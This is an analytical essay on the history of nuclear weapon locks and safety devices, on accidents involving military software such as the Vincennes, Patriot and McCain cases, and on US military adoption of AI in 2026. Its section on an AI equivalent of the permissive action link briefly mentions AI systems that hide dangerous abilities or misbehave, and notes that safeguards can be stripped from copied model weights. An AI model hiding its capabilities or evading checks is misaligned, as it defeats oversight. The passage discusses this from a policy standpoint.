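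*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, limits the chance of a nuclear explosion in any credible accident to one in a million. Sidney Drell, a physicist who led a review of warhead safety for Congress in 1990, put the chance that a single stronglink fails at less than one in a thousand. If two stronglinks fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Designers use two different mechanisms so that the same accident is less likely to defeat both.

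Every bomb also contains ordinary explosive. When two aircraft collided over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in two bombs went off as they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. *Insensitive high explosive* makes such a detonation very unlikely because it is so hard to set off by shock or fire. But it is heavier and takes up more room, so the Department of Defense does without it in some weapons.

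Unlike these devices, the *permissive action link* is meant to stop someone who holds the weapon and intends to use it. It is a coded switch that interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right number. Early models took four digits, and the latest take twelve. Some disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Sandia has always kept the lock separate from the safety switches, because a safety switch should keep its circuit broken until the last possible moment, while the lock should release as soon as a genuine order arrives.

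### How long the United States went without them

In December 1960 a congressional committee toured the American nuclear weapons in Europe, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as its scientific adviser. On a German airfield the group found a German pilot sitting in a plane loaded with American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

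Earlier that year, Sandia engineers had already shown Agnew a better answer, a coded switch that could protect demolition charges. A sensing device wouldn't work on these because they never fly, which leaves it nothing to detect. After taking office in January 1961, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. A White House order dated June 6, 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committed the government to buying locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. The laboratories got an extra $23 million for the work.

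Some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but many weapons had none for years afterward. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region still had no lock, and that some local commanders wanted them.

The table gives the American exposed period for each device. The period in the last column starts in 1957 because removable capsules provided much of the same protection until then.

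| Device | First fielded | In general use | Exposed years from 1945 | Exposed years from 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensing devices, warheads sent to Europe | 1959 | About 1961 | 16 | 4 |
| Coded locks of any kind, outside the Navy | 1962 | About 1976 | 31 | 19 |
| Coded switches inside the weapon, Europe | 1962 | After 1981 | More than 36 | More than 24 |
| Stronglinks | 1977 | After 1998 | More than 53 | More than 41 |
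| Insensitive high explosive | Late 1970s | Not yet | 81 so far | 69 so far |

Locks have two rows because coverage was partial for so long. In 1981, two decades after the first permissive action link, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. These require a code, so it is reasonable to count them, in which case the exposed period ended in about 1976. If only switches inside the weapon count, the period lasted at least five years longer. The Navy did without such locks for even longer, and its submarines relied on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew.

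Stronglinks spread slowly because older weapons had little or no room for them. Plummer and Greenwood noted in 1998 that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no stronglinks. As late as 2013, Sandia Lab News reported that a plant in Kansas City had just built its 1,000th stronglink for a refurbished submarine warhead.

A military can also install a safety device and not use it. The first bomb with the full set of stronglinks, the B61-5, went onto F-4 fighters that were too old to send the human-intent signal in flight. Stevens argued for sending it on the ground, when the crew unlocked the bomb. The Air Force chose to bypass the switch, so these planes stood on alert without one of the two main protections. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force once set the unlock code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

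The armed forces caused much of the delay. They insisted on changing the lock's name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, and some officers thought that civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks, partly because locks would let them spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. Sensing devices, which engineers called "goofproofers", met less resistance, though the Air Force told a Sandia manager that it had no goof-offs, and the Army never accepted that it needed the devices.

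Formal safety reviews spread faster than the locks did. The Air Force began reviewing its nuclear weapon systems in 1957 and had completed about 70 reviews by June 1960, when the Department of Defense ordered all the services to hold them. This is evidence against the guess that devices spread more easily than routines. But the locks, unlike the reviews, took authority over the weapons away from commanders, and a practice that takes authority away from someone may spread slowly whether it is a device or a routine.

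### Why the United States helped some states and refused others

Agnew came to believe that every nuclear power should have the locks. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said in 2007, and he included Iran. American governments have been much more selective, sharing safety and security technology with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but withholding key techniques from China and Pakistan.

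The older explanations focus on the risks to the United States. Helping another country with locks might look like approval of its new arsenal and encourage other states to build their own. It might also reduce a president's support at home. Finally, it might make the recipient bolder, since a government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire or give them to more units.

American history shows that this last fear is reasonable. Kennedy withheld weapons from the allies while there were no locks, and the prospect of locks removed his reason for doing so. But a bolder posture need not cancel out the benefit. If a lock cuts each fielded weapon's yearly chance of unauthorized use by nine tenths, the total risk still falls unless the state fields ten times as many weapons. The fear is stronger grounds for concern if safer weapons also make a government more willing to start a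 crisis, because locks don't prevent deliberate use.

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that these explanations leave out the technology itself. Ding used archives and interviews with senior people to reconstruct four cases. He argues that a simple device can spread once someone shares the idea, but a complex one also depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers can pass on only through regular contact. They need to trust their counterparts and know how to explain a safety device without revealing the design of the weapon around it.

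| Recipient | Period | Technology | Regular technical contact | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple | Little | Yes |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Not enough | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Yes |

The first permissive action links were simple in concept. Each was a coded switch in the weapon's arming circuit, placed where it was hard to reach. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, and a Soviet engineer could have learned the main idea from the speech alone.

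By the 1990s, designers had buried the locks deep inside the weapon and surrounded some of them with a skin that ruins the weapon if anyone tampers with it. It is hard to explain how to install such a lock without discussing the warhead. American and Russian weapons scientists built the trust such discussions require by working together for more than a decade, on storing and monitoring nuclear materials among other things. Similar exchanges with Chinese laboratories began in 1994 and stopped in 1999, the year a congressional committee publicly accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

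The Soviet case is the most useful for distinguishing Ding's explanation from the others. The United States helped Moscow between 1961 and 1963, the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, but refused to help Beijing in the 1990s, when relations were less hostile. If hostility or political cost had decided the matter, the United States should have refused Moscow and been more willing to help Beijing. Fear of rewarding a new nuclear state doesn't explain the refusal to China either, since China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

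The contrast between Russia and the two refusals is less convincing, because the cases differed in more than technical contact. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington feared that Russian weapons or material would be stolen, so it had a much stronger motive to help. The same fear led it to fund the contact between scientists. Better relations could also have produced both the contact and the sharing, and four cases with the same donor cannot rule this out.

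After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons, but not the locks. Part of the reason was Pakistan's own reluctance, since its officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch.

The line between simple and complex devices is also blurry, because a simple idea can be hard to build. The idea of an environmental sensing device is simple, but the general-purpose one that Sandia wanted around 1960 contained a piston whose diameter could vary by only about 20 millionths of an inch. Making it required new manufacturing methods, and Stevens credits a supplier's proprietary coating with saving the project. A country that had only the idea would still have needed years of work to build such a device.

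### What the other nuclear states installed

Ding's study explains whether the United States shared a device, but not whether or how soon the recipient put it on its weapons. The comparison of exposed periods depends on both. The United States took about 31 years from its first bomb to general use of coded locks. To reach general use within 31 years of their own first tests, the Soviet Union would have had to finish by 1980, Britain by 1983, France by 1991 and China by 1995. Pakistan has until 2029 and North Korea until 2037.

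Britain missed its date for adopting coded locks, even though it was the closest of all the recipients to the American program. The Royal Air Force kept its own nuclear bombs until 1998, and they never had a coded lock. Ground crews armed them with a cylindrical key much like the one for a bicycle lock. In the 1960s the Royal Navy had also resisted locks on its submarine missiles, arguing that it would be insulting to suggest senior officers might disobey orders. The air force's bombs went without coded locks for about 46 years, so the locks spread to Britain more slowly than the weapon did.

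Pakistan may be the opposite case. Its officials have said since the 2000s that their weapons have code locks of Pakistani design. If so, Pakistan went without locks for perhaps ten years after its 1998 tests, or about twenty years counting from the late 1980s, and added them faster than the United States did, without using American ones. But outsiders cannot inspect the weapons, and a government that wants to reassure the world has good reason to say it has locks.

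Sources disagree about the Soviet Union. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that the Americans first approached the Soviets about locks in 1971, which would be well after Ding's first case, and that the Soviets were not interested. He wrote that they relied on people who watched other people. But the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov implied that they did have technical controls at some point. Both may be right about different years or different weapons.

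John Morse, a former Pentagon official, complained in 1971 that the United States had not yet pushed for nuclear safety cooperation with France. American help followed in the 1970s, but that does not establish when locks came into general use on French weapons.

China and India long protected their weapons by keeping most warheads apart from the missiles. This provides some of the protection of a coded lock, as the removable capsule did in early American bombs, so it would be unfair to count every year without coded locks as a year of exposure. The protection is weakening as both countries put missiles on submarines and in sealed canisters, which require the warhead to be in place already. Their period of exposure arguably began with those deployments, which are fairly recent.

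Britain had American help but installed no locks on its own bombs, while Pakistan was refused the locks and says it built some. These cases suggest that a military's view of locks can matter more than whether anyone offers to share them, though there are only two cases and one relies on a government's word.

### A permissive action link for AI

Some US officials have proposed finding an AI safeguard equivalent to the permissive action link, one so clearly in everyone's interest that the United States would give it even to a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which draws on the same precedent, warns that helping China with safety could also advance its AI capabilities. It suggests that discussing risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation.

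Ding's finding implies that the officials should first ask how complex the safeguard is. A rule that a human must approve any use of nuclear weapons is a simple idea that two leaders can agree on at a meeting, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024. Methods for testing whether an AI system hides dangerous abilities, or for catching it when it misbehaves, are more like the locks of the 1990s. They change quickly, and using them well requires detailed knowledge of how the system works, so explaining them fully could reveal how to build a better AI system.

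If that is right, RAND's cautious approach has a drawback. Incident reports are easier to exchange safely, but exchanging them gives engineers on the two sides less practice at working out what they can tell each other. RAND recognizes part of the problem, since it also concludes that later cooperation may depend on engagement between experts now.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is limited because a permissive action link works by being inside a physical object that is hard to copy or take apart. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's trained parameters can alter them and may be able to remove the safeguards. An AI lock would therefore have to protect something harder to copy, such as the computers that run the model, or depend on developers keeping the parameters secret. It would also need the cooperation of private companies, whereas government laboratories designed the nuclear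 locks.

Contact between American and Chinese nuclear experts shows that trust can build slowly and that governments can easily lose it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford program that worked on threats such as nuclear terrorism from 2014 to 2020. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit, reports that rivalry has since derailed the official side of this work. In July 2026, NTI helped bring unofficial experts from both countries together at the center. Scientific cooperation between the two countries began in the early 1970s, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). More than twenty years later, the United States still would not share its more advanced locks with China.

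## Warship and missile-defense software: four cases of automation in use

Software that helps a crew decide what to shoot at or where to steer can work as its designers specified and still lead people to make a fatal mistake. That makes it a closer precedent for military AI than the aircraft carrier or the nuclear bomb. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines four American cases, three accidents and one success, and traces all four outcomes to how the armed forces acquired the software, often a decade or more before the event.

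Military software projects have usually followed the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and codes the system to match them, and testing comes at the end. Operators don't see the system until then, when its basic design is too expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage, long before operators see the system.

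He expects this to cause three problems: screens and controls that confuse users, hazards that stay hidden though an operator would have spotted them, and hazards that surface in testing too late to be fixed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Ding that an early control panel for the Patriot missile system was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

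### The Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, classifies them and pairs weapons with targets. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Aegis correctly measured the plane's altitude and showed it climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. According to Ding, the official investigations mainly blamed human error, including the crew's tendency to see the attack they expected. The Navy's report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

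Aegis did not display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out by comparing altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had used forerunners of Aegis in the Vietnam War, argued for adding an indicator in the mid-1970s. His managers replied that the display had little room, that crews might have too much to read, and that the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe accepts that some of these objections were fair. Testing a prototype with crews could have settled the argument, but he recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The officers who advised RCA had never operated such a system.

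Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who reconstructed the shootdown in a 1992 thesis, offers another explanation. Aegis gives each radar contact a track number, and it may have automatically changed the airliner's from 4474 to 4131. By the time the crew asked about 4474, the computer had given that number to an American plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The crew would then have received an accurate reading for the American plane instead of the airliner.

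These explanations call for different fixes. Jaffe's indicator would have helped a crew that was misreading a column of changing numbers. If Dotterway is right, the crew instead needed an alert that the track number had changed, because the indicator would have shown the Navy plane descending and reinforced their mistake. Either flaw could have been found in the 1970s, when RCA wrote the requirements, or in later trials at sea. But those trials were unrealistic, and before the shootdown congressional auditors had gathered evidence that test crews could predict roughly when and from what direction a simulated attack would come.

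Design was only part of the problem. One officer directing the ship's weapons disliked computers and stuck notes on his screen. The captain's pursuit of Iranian gunboats also left everyone less time to think.

### Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is the U.S. Army's mobile air defense system. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, traces the failure to the way the system's computer kept time.

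After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer converted this count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion lost about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the battery had been running. At the speed GAO used in its calculations, roughly 2,000 meters per second, the error was:

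0.0034 seconds per hour × 2,000 meters per second ≈ 7 meters per hour

Data from Israel showed that the Patriot's range gate was off by 20 percent after eight hours of operation, or 2.5 percent an hour. The system loses its target when the error reaches 50 percent, so a battery could run for about 20 hours before it stopped working against Scuds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its range gate was off by 687 meters.

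The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack.

| February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot office in Alabama receives the Israeli data |
| 16 | It releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users about "very long run times" but gives no number of hours |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Ding writes that nobody made the upgrade a priority, while Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport took time. The crew could have stayed safe without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which reset the clock and took no more than 90 seconds. Telling crews to restart every few hours would have been enough, but the officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough to need it, and they never used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit.

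The Dhahran case supports Ding's point that developers can lose touch with users, but it fits less well with his emphasis on early design. The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in each place. A soldier consulted in the 1970s would probably have expected the same. The Army was still able to change the software later, and modified it six times during the conflict. It most needed better contact with its crews after the system was in the field.

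### The Patriot friendly-fire deaths, 2003

Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in the first weeks of the Iraq War. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot found a Patriot radar locked onto his plane and destroyed the radar with a missile, without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

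The software had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and could mistake a plane for an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. According to Ding, a Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in earlier training exercises. The task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

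Ding starts his answer in 1985, when the contractor Raytheon began to modernize the software. The new automatic modes relied on soldiers to step in when the software made a mistake, but nobody tested whether soldiers could do so until the design was nearly complete. This is his best evidence. The hazard persisted for years even though testers, soldiers and pilots all knew about it.

Other parts of the case fit the older theories better. When two Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track, which may have happened with the F/A-18. Normal accident theory predicts this kind of unexpected interaction. Testers had also found that a Patriot could mistake a plane for a missile aimed at its radar, but the Army left this out of crew training. Changing the software by then may have been expensive, but warning the crews would have cost very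 little. High reliability theory, which emphasizes training and learning from failure, explains that omission more directly than Ding's theory does. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much with so little time. He may be right, though a crew that knew about the error would at least have had a reason to hesitate.

### The McCain, 2017

In the 2000s the US Navy wanted to run a destroyer's bridge with as few as three sailors. In 2008 it hired Northrop Grumman to replace the traditional steering and speed controls with a touch-screen system, which first went to sea in 2011. In a December 2019 ProPublica investigation, Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed how this system helped steer the *John S. McCain* into the path of a tanker.

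After months of false alarms, the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the system and often ran it in backup mode. In normal mode, two sailors each had to press a button before steering passed from one console to another. Backup mode removed this safeguard so that sailors elsewhere could take over if the bridge was destroyed. Neither Sanchez nor the Navy fully understood the risk of using backup mode.

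Before dawn on August 21, 2017, near Singapore, Sanchez saw that his helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, and told a second sailor to take over the speed. In the process, someone also moved the steering to the second console. The only sign of this on each screen was a small box with green text. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no effect and called out that he had lost steering.

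The handover had also separated the controls for the two propellers. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only the left propeller slowed, and the destroyer swung left. Sanchez saw that the rudders were straight and could not understand why his ship was turning. Sailors then misused an emergency button, and steering changed hands three times in 16 seconds. The tanker hit the destroyer three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call, killing ten sailors.

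The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the steering had worked throughout. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to poor training and procedures. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy prosecuted Sanchez and the chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen. The chief had himself received at most an hour of instruction.

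The Navy had several chances to catch the problem. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that eight of the first 12 ships to get an integrated bridge intermittently lost control of their throttles when changing speed quickly. That fault took nine months to fix. Most of the sailors interviewed avoided the touch-screen throttle because they considered it unusable. The Navy has its own experts on designing controls for people, at Dahlgren in Virginia, but nobody had asked them to review the throttle. In September 2018 the U.S. Naval Institute published an article asking why the Navy had held people accountable but not its acquisition system. Ding later made a similar argument.

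The same U.S. Navy review also shows that the organization mattered, because submarines and surface ships handled similar technology very differently. When a submarine gets a new system, its orders list which crew qualifications no longer count and set out a plan for earning them again. Surface ships had nothing equivalent, and the plan for the *McCain*'s upgrade left out training for the enlisted sailors at the helm. All the ships had the same basic navigation equipment, but inspectors found an average of six faults in it on a submarine and 35 on a cruiser, destroyer or minesweeper. These figures measure how well the equipment was maintained, not how often the ships collided.

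When the Navy surveyed its crews after the crash, they overwhelmingly wanted levers back, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Task & Purpose, citing the safety board's findings, reports that levers make it easier for a sailor to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. The Navy planned to refit 32 destroyers over seven years.

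The Navy was slow to install physical throttles. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan 2023) describes sailors from the destroyer *Fitzgerald* practicing on the new controls ashore, a year before their ship was due to get them. The *Fitzgerald* had no touch-screen bridge at the time of its fatal collision in 2017, but by 2023 it had an older version of the system. The Navy therefore seems to have installed the old design on at least one more ship after the *McCain* crash. One officer said that the software included changes the crew had requested, so Ding is too pessimistic when he finds no evidence that the redesign would draw on sailors' input.

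### The Kabul airlift, 2021

In August 2021 the US military and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The Air Force scheduled takeoffs and landings with planning software from Kessel Run, its own software team. The evacuation involved far more flights than the team had designed the software for, and the software sometimes failed to load.

Kessel Run fixed this within 12 hours by adding computing power and fitting the missions into a more compact display. Its engineers tested each change on a separate copy while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. Ding contrasts this with the project Kessel Run replaced, which Lockheed Martin won in 2006 and which still had little contact with users a decade later.

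Nothing went badly wrong, so there was no accident investigation, and much of the praise comes from people who built or commanded the system. The stakes were also lower than on the *Vincennes*. A scheduling error could have left a plane without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land in a country that would not take its passengers. Ding thinks high reliability theory cannot explain the success, because a 17-day scramble left no time for continuous learning. But engineers who follow the guidance of the people closest to the problem are doing much of what the Berkeley researchers admired on carrier decks.

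### Whether four cases can decide between the theories

The theories disagree most about where to look for the cause of an accident.

| Theory | Where the trouble starts | Evidence that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's software development theory | In the requirements and design, years before use | Patriot's trouble recognizing friendly aircraft, known but not fixed |
| High reliability theory | In how a unit trains and learns | The *McCain*'s untrained helmsmen, and the submarines' stricter rules |
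| Normal accident theory | In interactions too complex to foresee | Patriot's false missile tracks, and perhaps the *Vincennes* track numbers |

Ding chose accidents that other writers had already used to illustrate the older theories, and he found design failures in each one. This is good evidence that the older theories miss a cause. It doesn't show how important that cause is, because he started from accidents and then looked at how the software had been developed. For example, if 95 percent of military systems used the waterfall model and it had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would still all involve waterfall software about 86 percent of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

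Systems that did not have accidents matter just as much. The *McCain*'s navigation system ran on other destroyers for years without a major incident, so its bad interface was not enough to cause a collision. The *McCain*'s crew was also tired and poorly trained, and the ship was in one of the world's busiest straits. Kabul is the only case with a different development method, but it also differs from the others in purpose, stakes and duration.

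The theories also overlap too much for us to distinguish between them using any one case. Ding himself argues that bad procurement can make a system needlessly complex and make it harder for a crew to become reliable. A fairer test would compare accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways. Such a comparison may become possible as the Navy moves Aegis toward continuous updates.

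For now, Ding's advice to involve operators early is reasonable even without knowing how many accidents it would prevent, and it isn't new. A Defense Science Board study criticized the waterfall approach in 1987, a year before the *Vincennes* shootdown, according to the National Academies' *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010). In its 2019 study of military software, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that the 1987 study "pretty much said it all" and that little seemed to be changing.

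### Whether fixes reach foreign buyers

Allies that buy Patriot or Aegis also need every later correction and the training that goes with it. In the Gulf War, the U.S. Army learned about the clock error from Israel, whose commanders had attached data recorders to the Patriots they controlled. American commanders had the same recorders but declined to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. GAO gives the date on which the corrected software reached Dhahran but no date for Israel, so it is unclear whether Israel was also the first to get the fix.

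Israel was able to find the fault, but the Army's office in Alabama supplied the correction. A buyer in that position can monitor its equipment closely and still have to wait for the seller to fix a fault.

Training may be even harder to transfer, because equipment with the same name can differ from ship to ship. Defense Daily's *U.S. Navy Looks to Neck Down 18 Configurations of Ship Control Systems* reports nine variants of ship controls on the *McCain*'s class of destroyer alone. A sailor may not find the same controls on the next American destroyer, and American instructions are even less likely to fit a foreign navy's equipment exactly.

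The American dates for the touch-screen bridge are fairly clear. The Navy fielded it in 2011, sent every destroyer new instructions after the 2017 crash, and from late 2018 required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control properly. The exposed period, from fielding to safeguard, was therefore about seven years for the procedure and will be about 15 years for the physical throttles if the refit finishes on schedule around the end of 2026.

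Here the routine spread faster than the device, contrary to the guess drawn from Horowitz's theory. The same was possible at Dhahran, where a clear instruction to restart could have arrived days before the software fix. Neither routine took authority away from anyone, which fits the pattern of the nuclear safety reviews. But the Navy can issue an instruction without everyone learning it, and the *McCain*'s manual was three years out of date.

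Ding studied only American cases, because he had access to archives and people to interview there. His work therefore can't be used to judge foreign buyers by this measure. Comparing Japan's Aegis destroyers or Germany's Patriots with American ones would require knowing when each country received a correction and when it retrained its crews.

Recent accidents do not fill the gap. Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, but Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, does not identify the weapon, so Patriot may not have been involved. The leader, the U.S. Navy, still has friendly-fire accidents too. In December 2024 its cruiser *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s.

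## The United States military and AI

The United States has the world's richest armed forces, with about $1 trillion in appropriations for 2026, and it can buy AI from the American companies that build the leading models. Even with these advantages, its military has adopted AI unevenly so far. It has taken up targeting software and chatbots quickly, but its drones still need a lot of help from human pilots.

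### What the military uses in 2026

The best-known system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staff sort intelligence and process targets. The Pentagon has been developing Maven since 2017, mostly with computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. According to an intelligence official cited in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), computer vision raised the number of targets staff processed in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

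In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets. The average is:

13,000 targets ÷ 38 days ≈ 340 targets a day

That is about a third of what Maven could reportedly handle with computer vision alone, and 7 percent of what it could handle with Claude. The busiest days were probably far above the average, and staff may reject many of the targets they process. Even so, finding targets does not seem to have limited the campaign. The limit may have been the number of aircraft, munitions or people who approve strikes, and a faster Maven would not have increased any of those.

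The figures also measure the speed of targeting, not whether the targets were the right ones. An airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the US military opened a formal investigation. Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI.

Staff can also use general-purpose chatbots through GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon has made such tools available to millions of people, according to Scott Sullivan's *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026). Officials who spoke anonymously for Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) had mixed views of the platform. One refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and estimates getting as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. That official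 cannot connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or use it to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Access may be uneven, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. But if the official's estimate is even roughly right, the military gets less out of these models than a person with a private subscription does.

Nearly all of this speeds up work that the military already did. Horowitz would not count that as a major military innovation. The AI strategy that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 sets a similar standard, calling for an "AI-first" force that re-imagines how it operates instead of adding AI to existing routines. Steckler concludes that this has not happened. In his view, faster strikes on Iran have neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. Only his claim about how America fights bears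 on adoption, because a military can adopt a new way of fighting and still lose.

### Steckler's eight obstacles

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, is a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI. His study draws on his Army experience and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. It starts from Horowitz's theory and from Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. It then sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the test case. The last column of this table applies Horowitz's distinction and is not from Steckler's study.

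| Obstacle | One of Steckler's examples | Mainly money or organization? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models small enough for a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Neither, at least until research solves them |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent a decade treating drones as helpers for helicopters | Organization |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one drone | Organization |
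| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Organization, much of it outside the military |
| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Money, and years to build factories |
| Testing and evaluation | Testing takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Both |
| Integration complexities | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Organization |
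| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Organization |

Five of Steckler's eight categories are mainly organizational, but he does not try to measure how much delay each one causes. He also looks closely at only one military, so he cannot show that a more flexible one would have done better. His categories are most useful as a list of possible causes of delay to investigate.

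The most persuasive example is one he saw from the inside. In 2006 the Army paired drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq. The colonel in command said missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. In 2014 the Army began to put the two under one command, using an aging drone called the Shadow. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the weather that Apaches could. The Army used it to scout for helicopter pilots, much as the Royal Navy first wanted carrier planes to spot for battleships.

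Units started leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the program going until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. The Army's large budget may have made this worse, since a poorer army could hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a failing program. The Army also took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

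The industrial obstacle is financial, but it doesn't fit Horowitz's measure well, because he expects a technology with a civilian market to be cheap for everyone. Drones have a large civilian market, but Chinese drones make up more than 80 percent of it, and the United States restricts the use of Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive". Even if that is an exaggeration, the price of a drone clearly depends on whose parts the buyer will use.

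### Three drone programs

In 2011 the US Navy received an urgent request from the field, and the next year it gave Northrop Grumman $262 million to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that watches for targets. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. The Navy then grounded the fleet for months after a series of accidents in 2020, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. Steckler uses the Fire Scout to show that a quick contract does not remove the need for testing, though testing was only part of the six-year delay because engineers were still developing the aircraft. The accidents also show that years of assessment do not guarantee a safe aircraft.

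The Biden administration tried to move faster with Replicator, a program it launched in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, the program had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget line and drew on the services' money, and the services insisted on using their existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. Two officials who worked on the program told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason it fell short, though he also blames weak American manufacturing.

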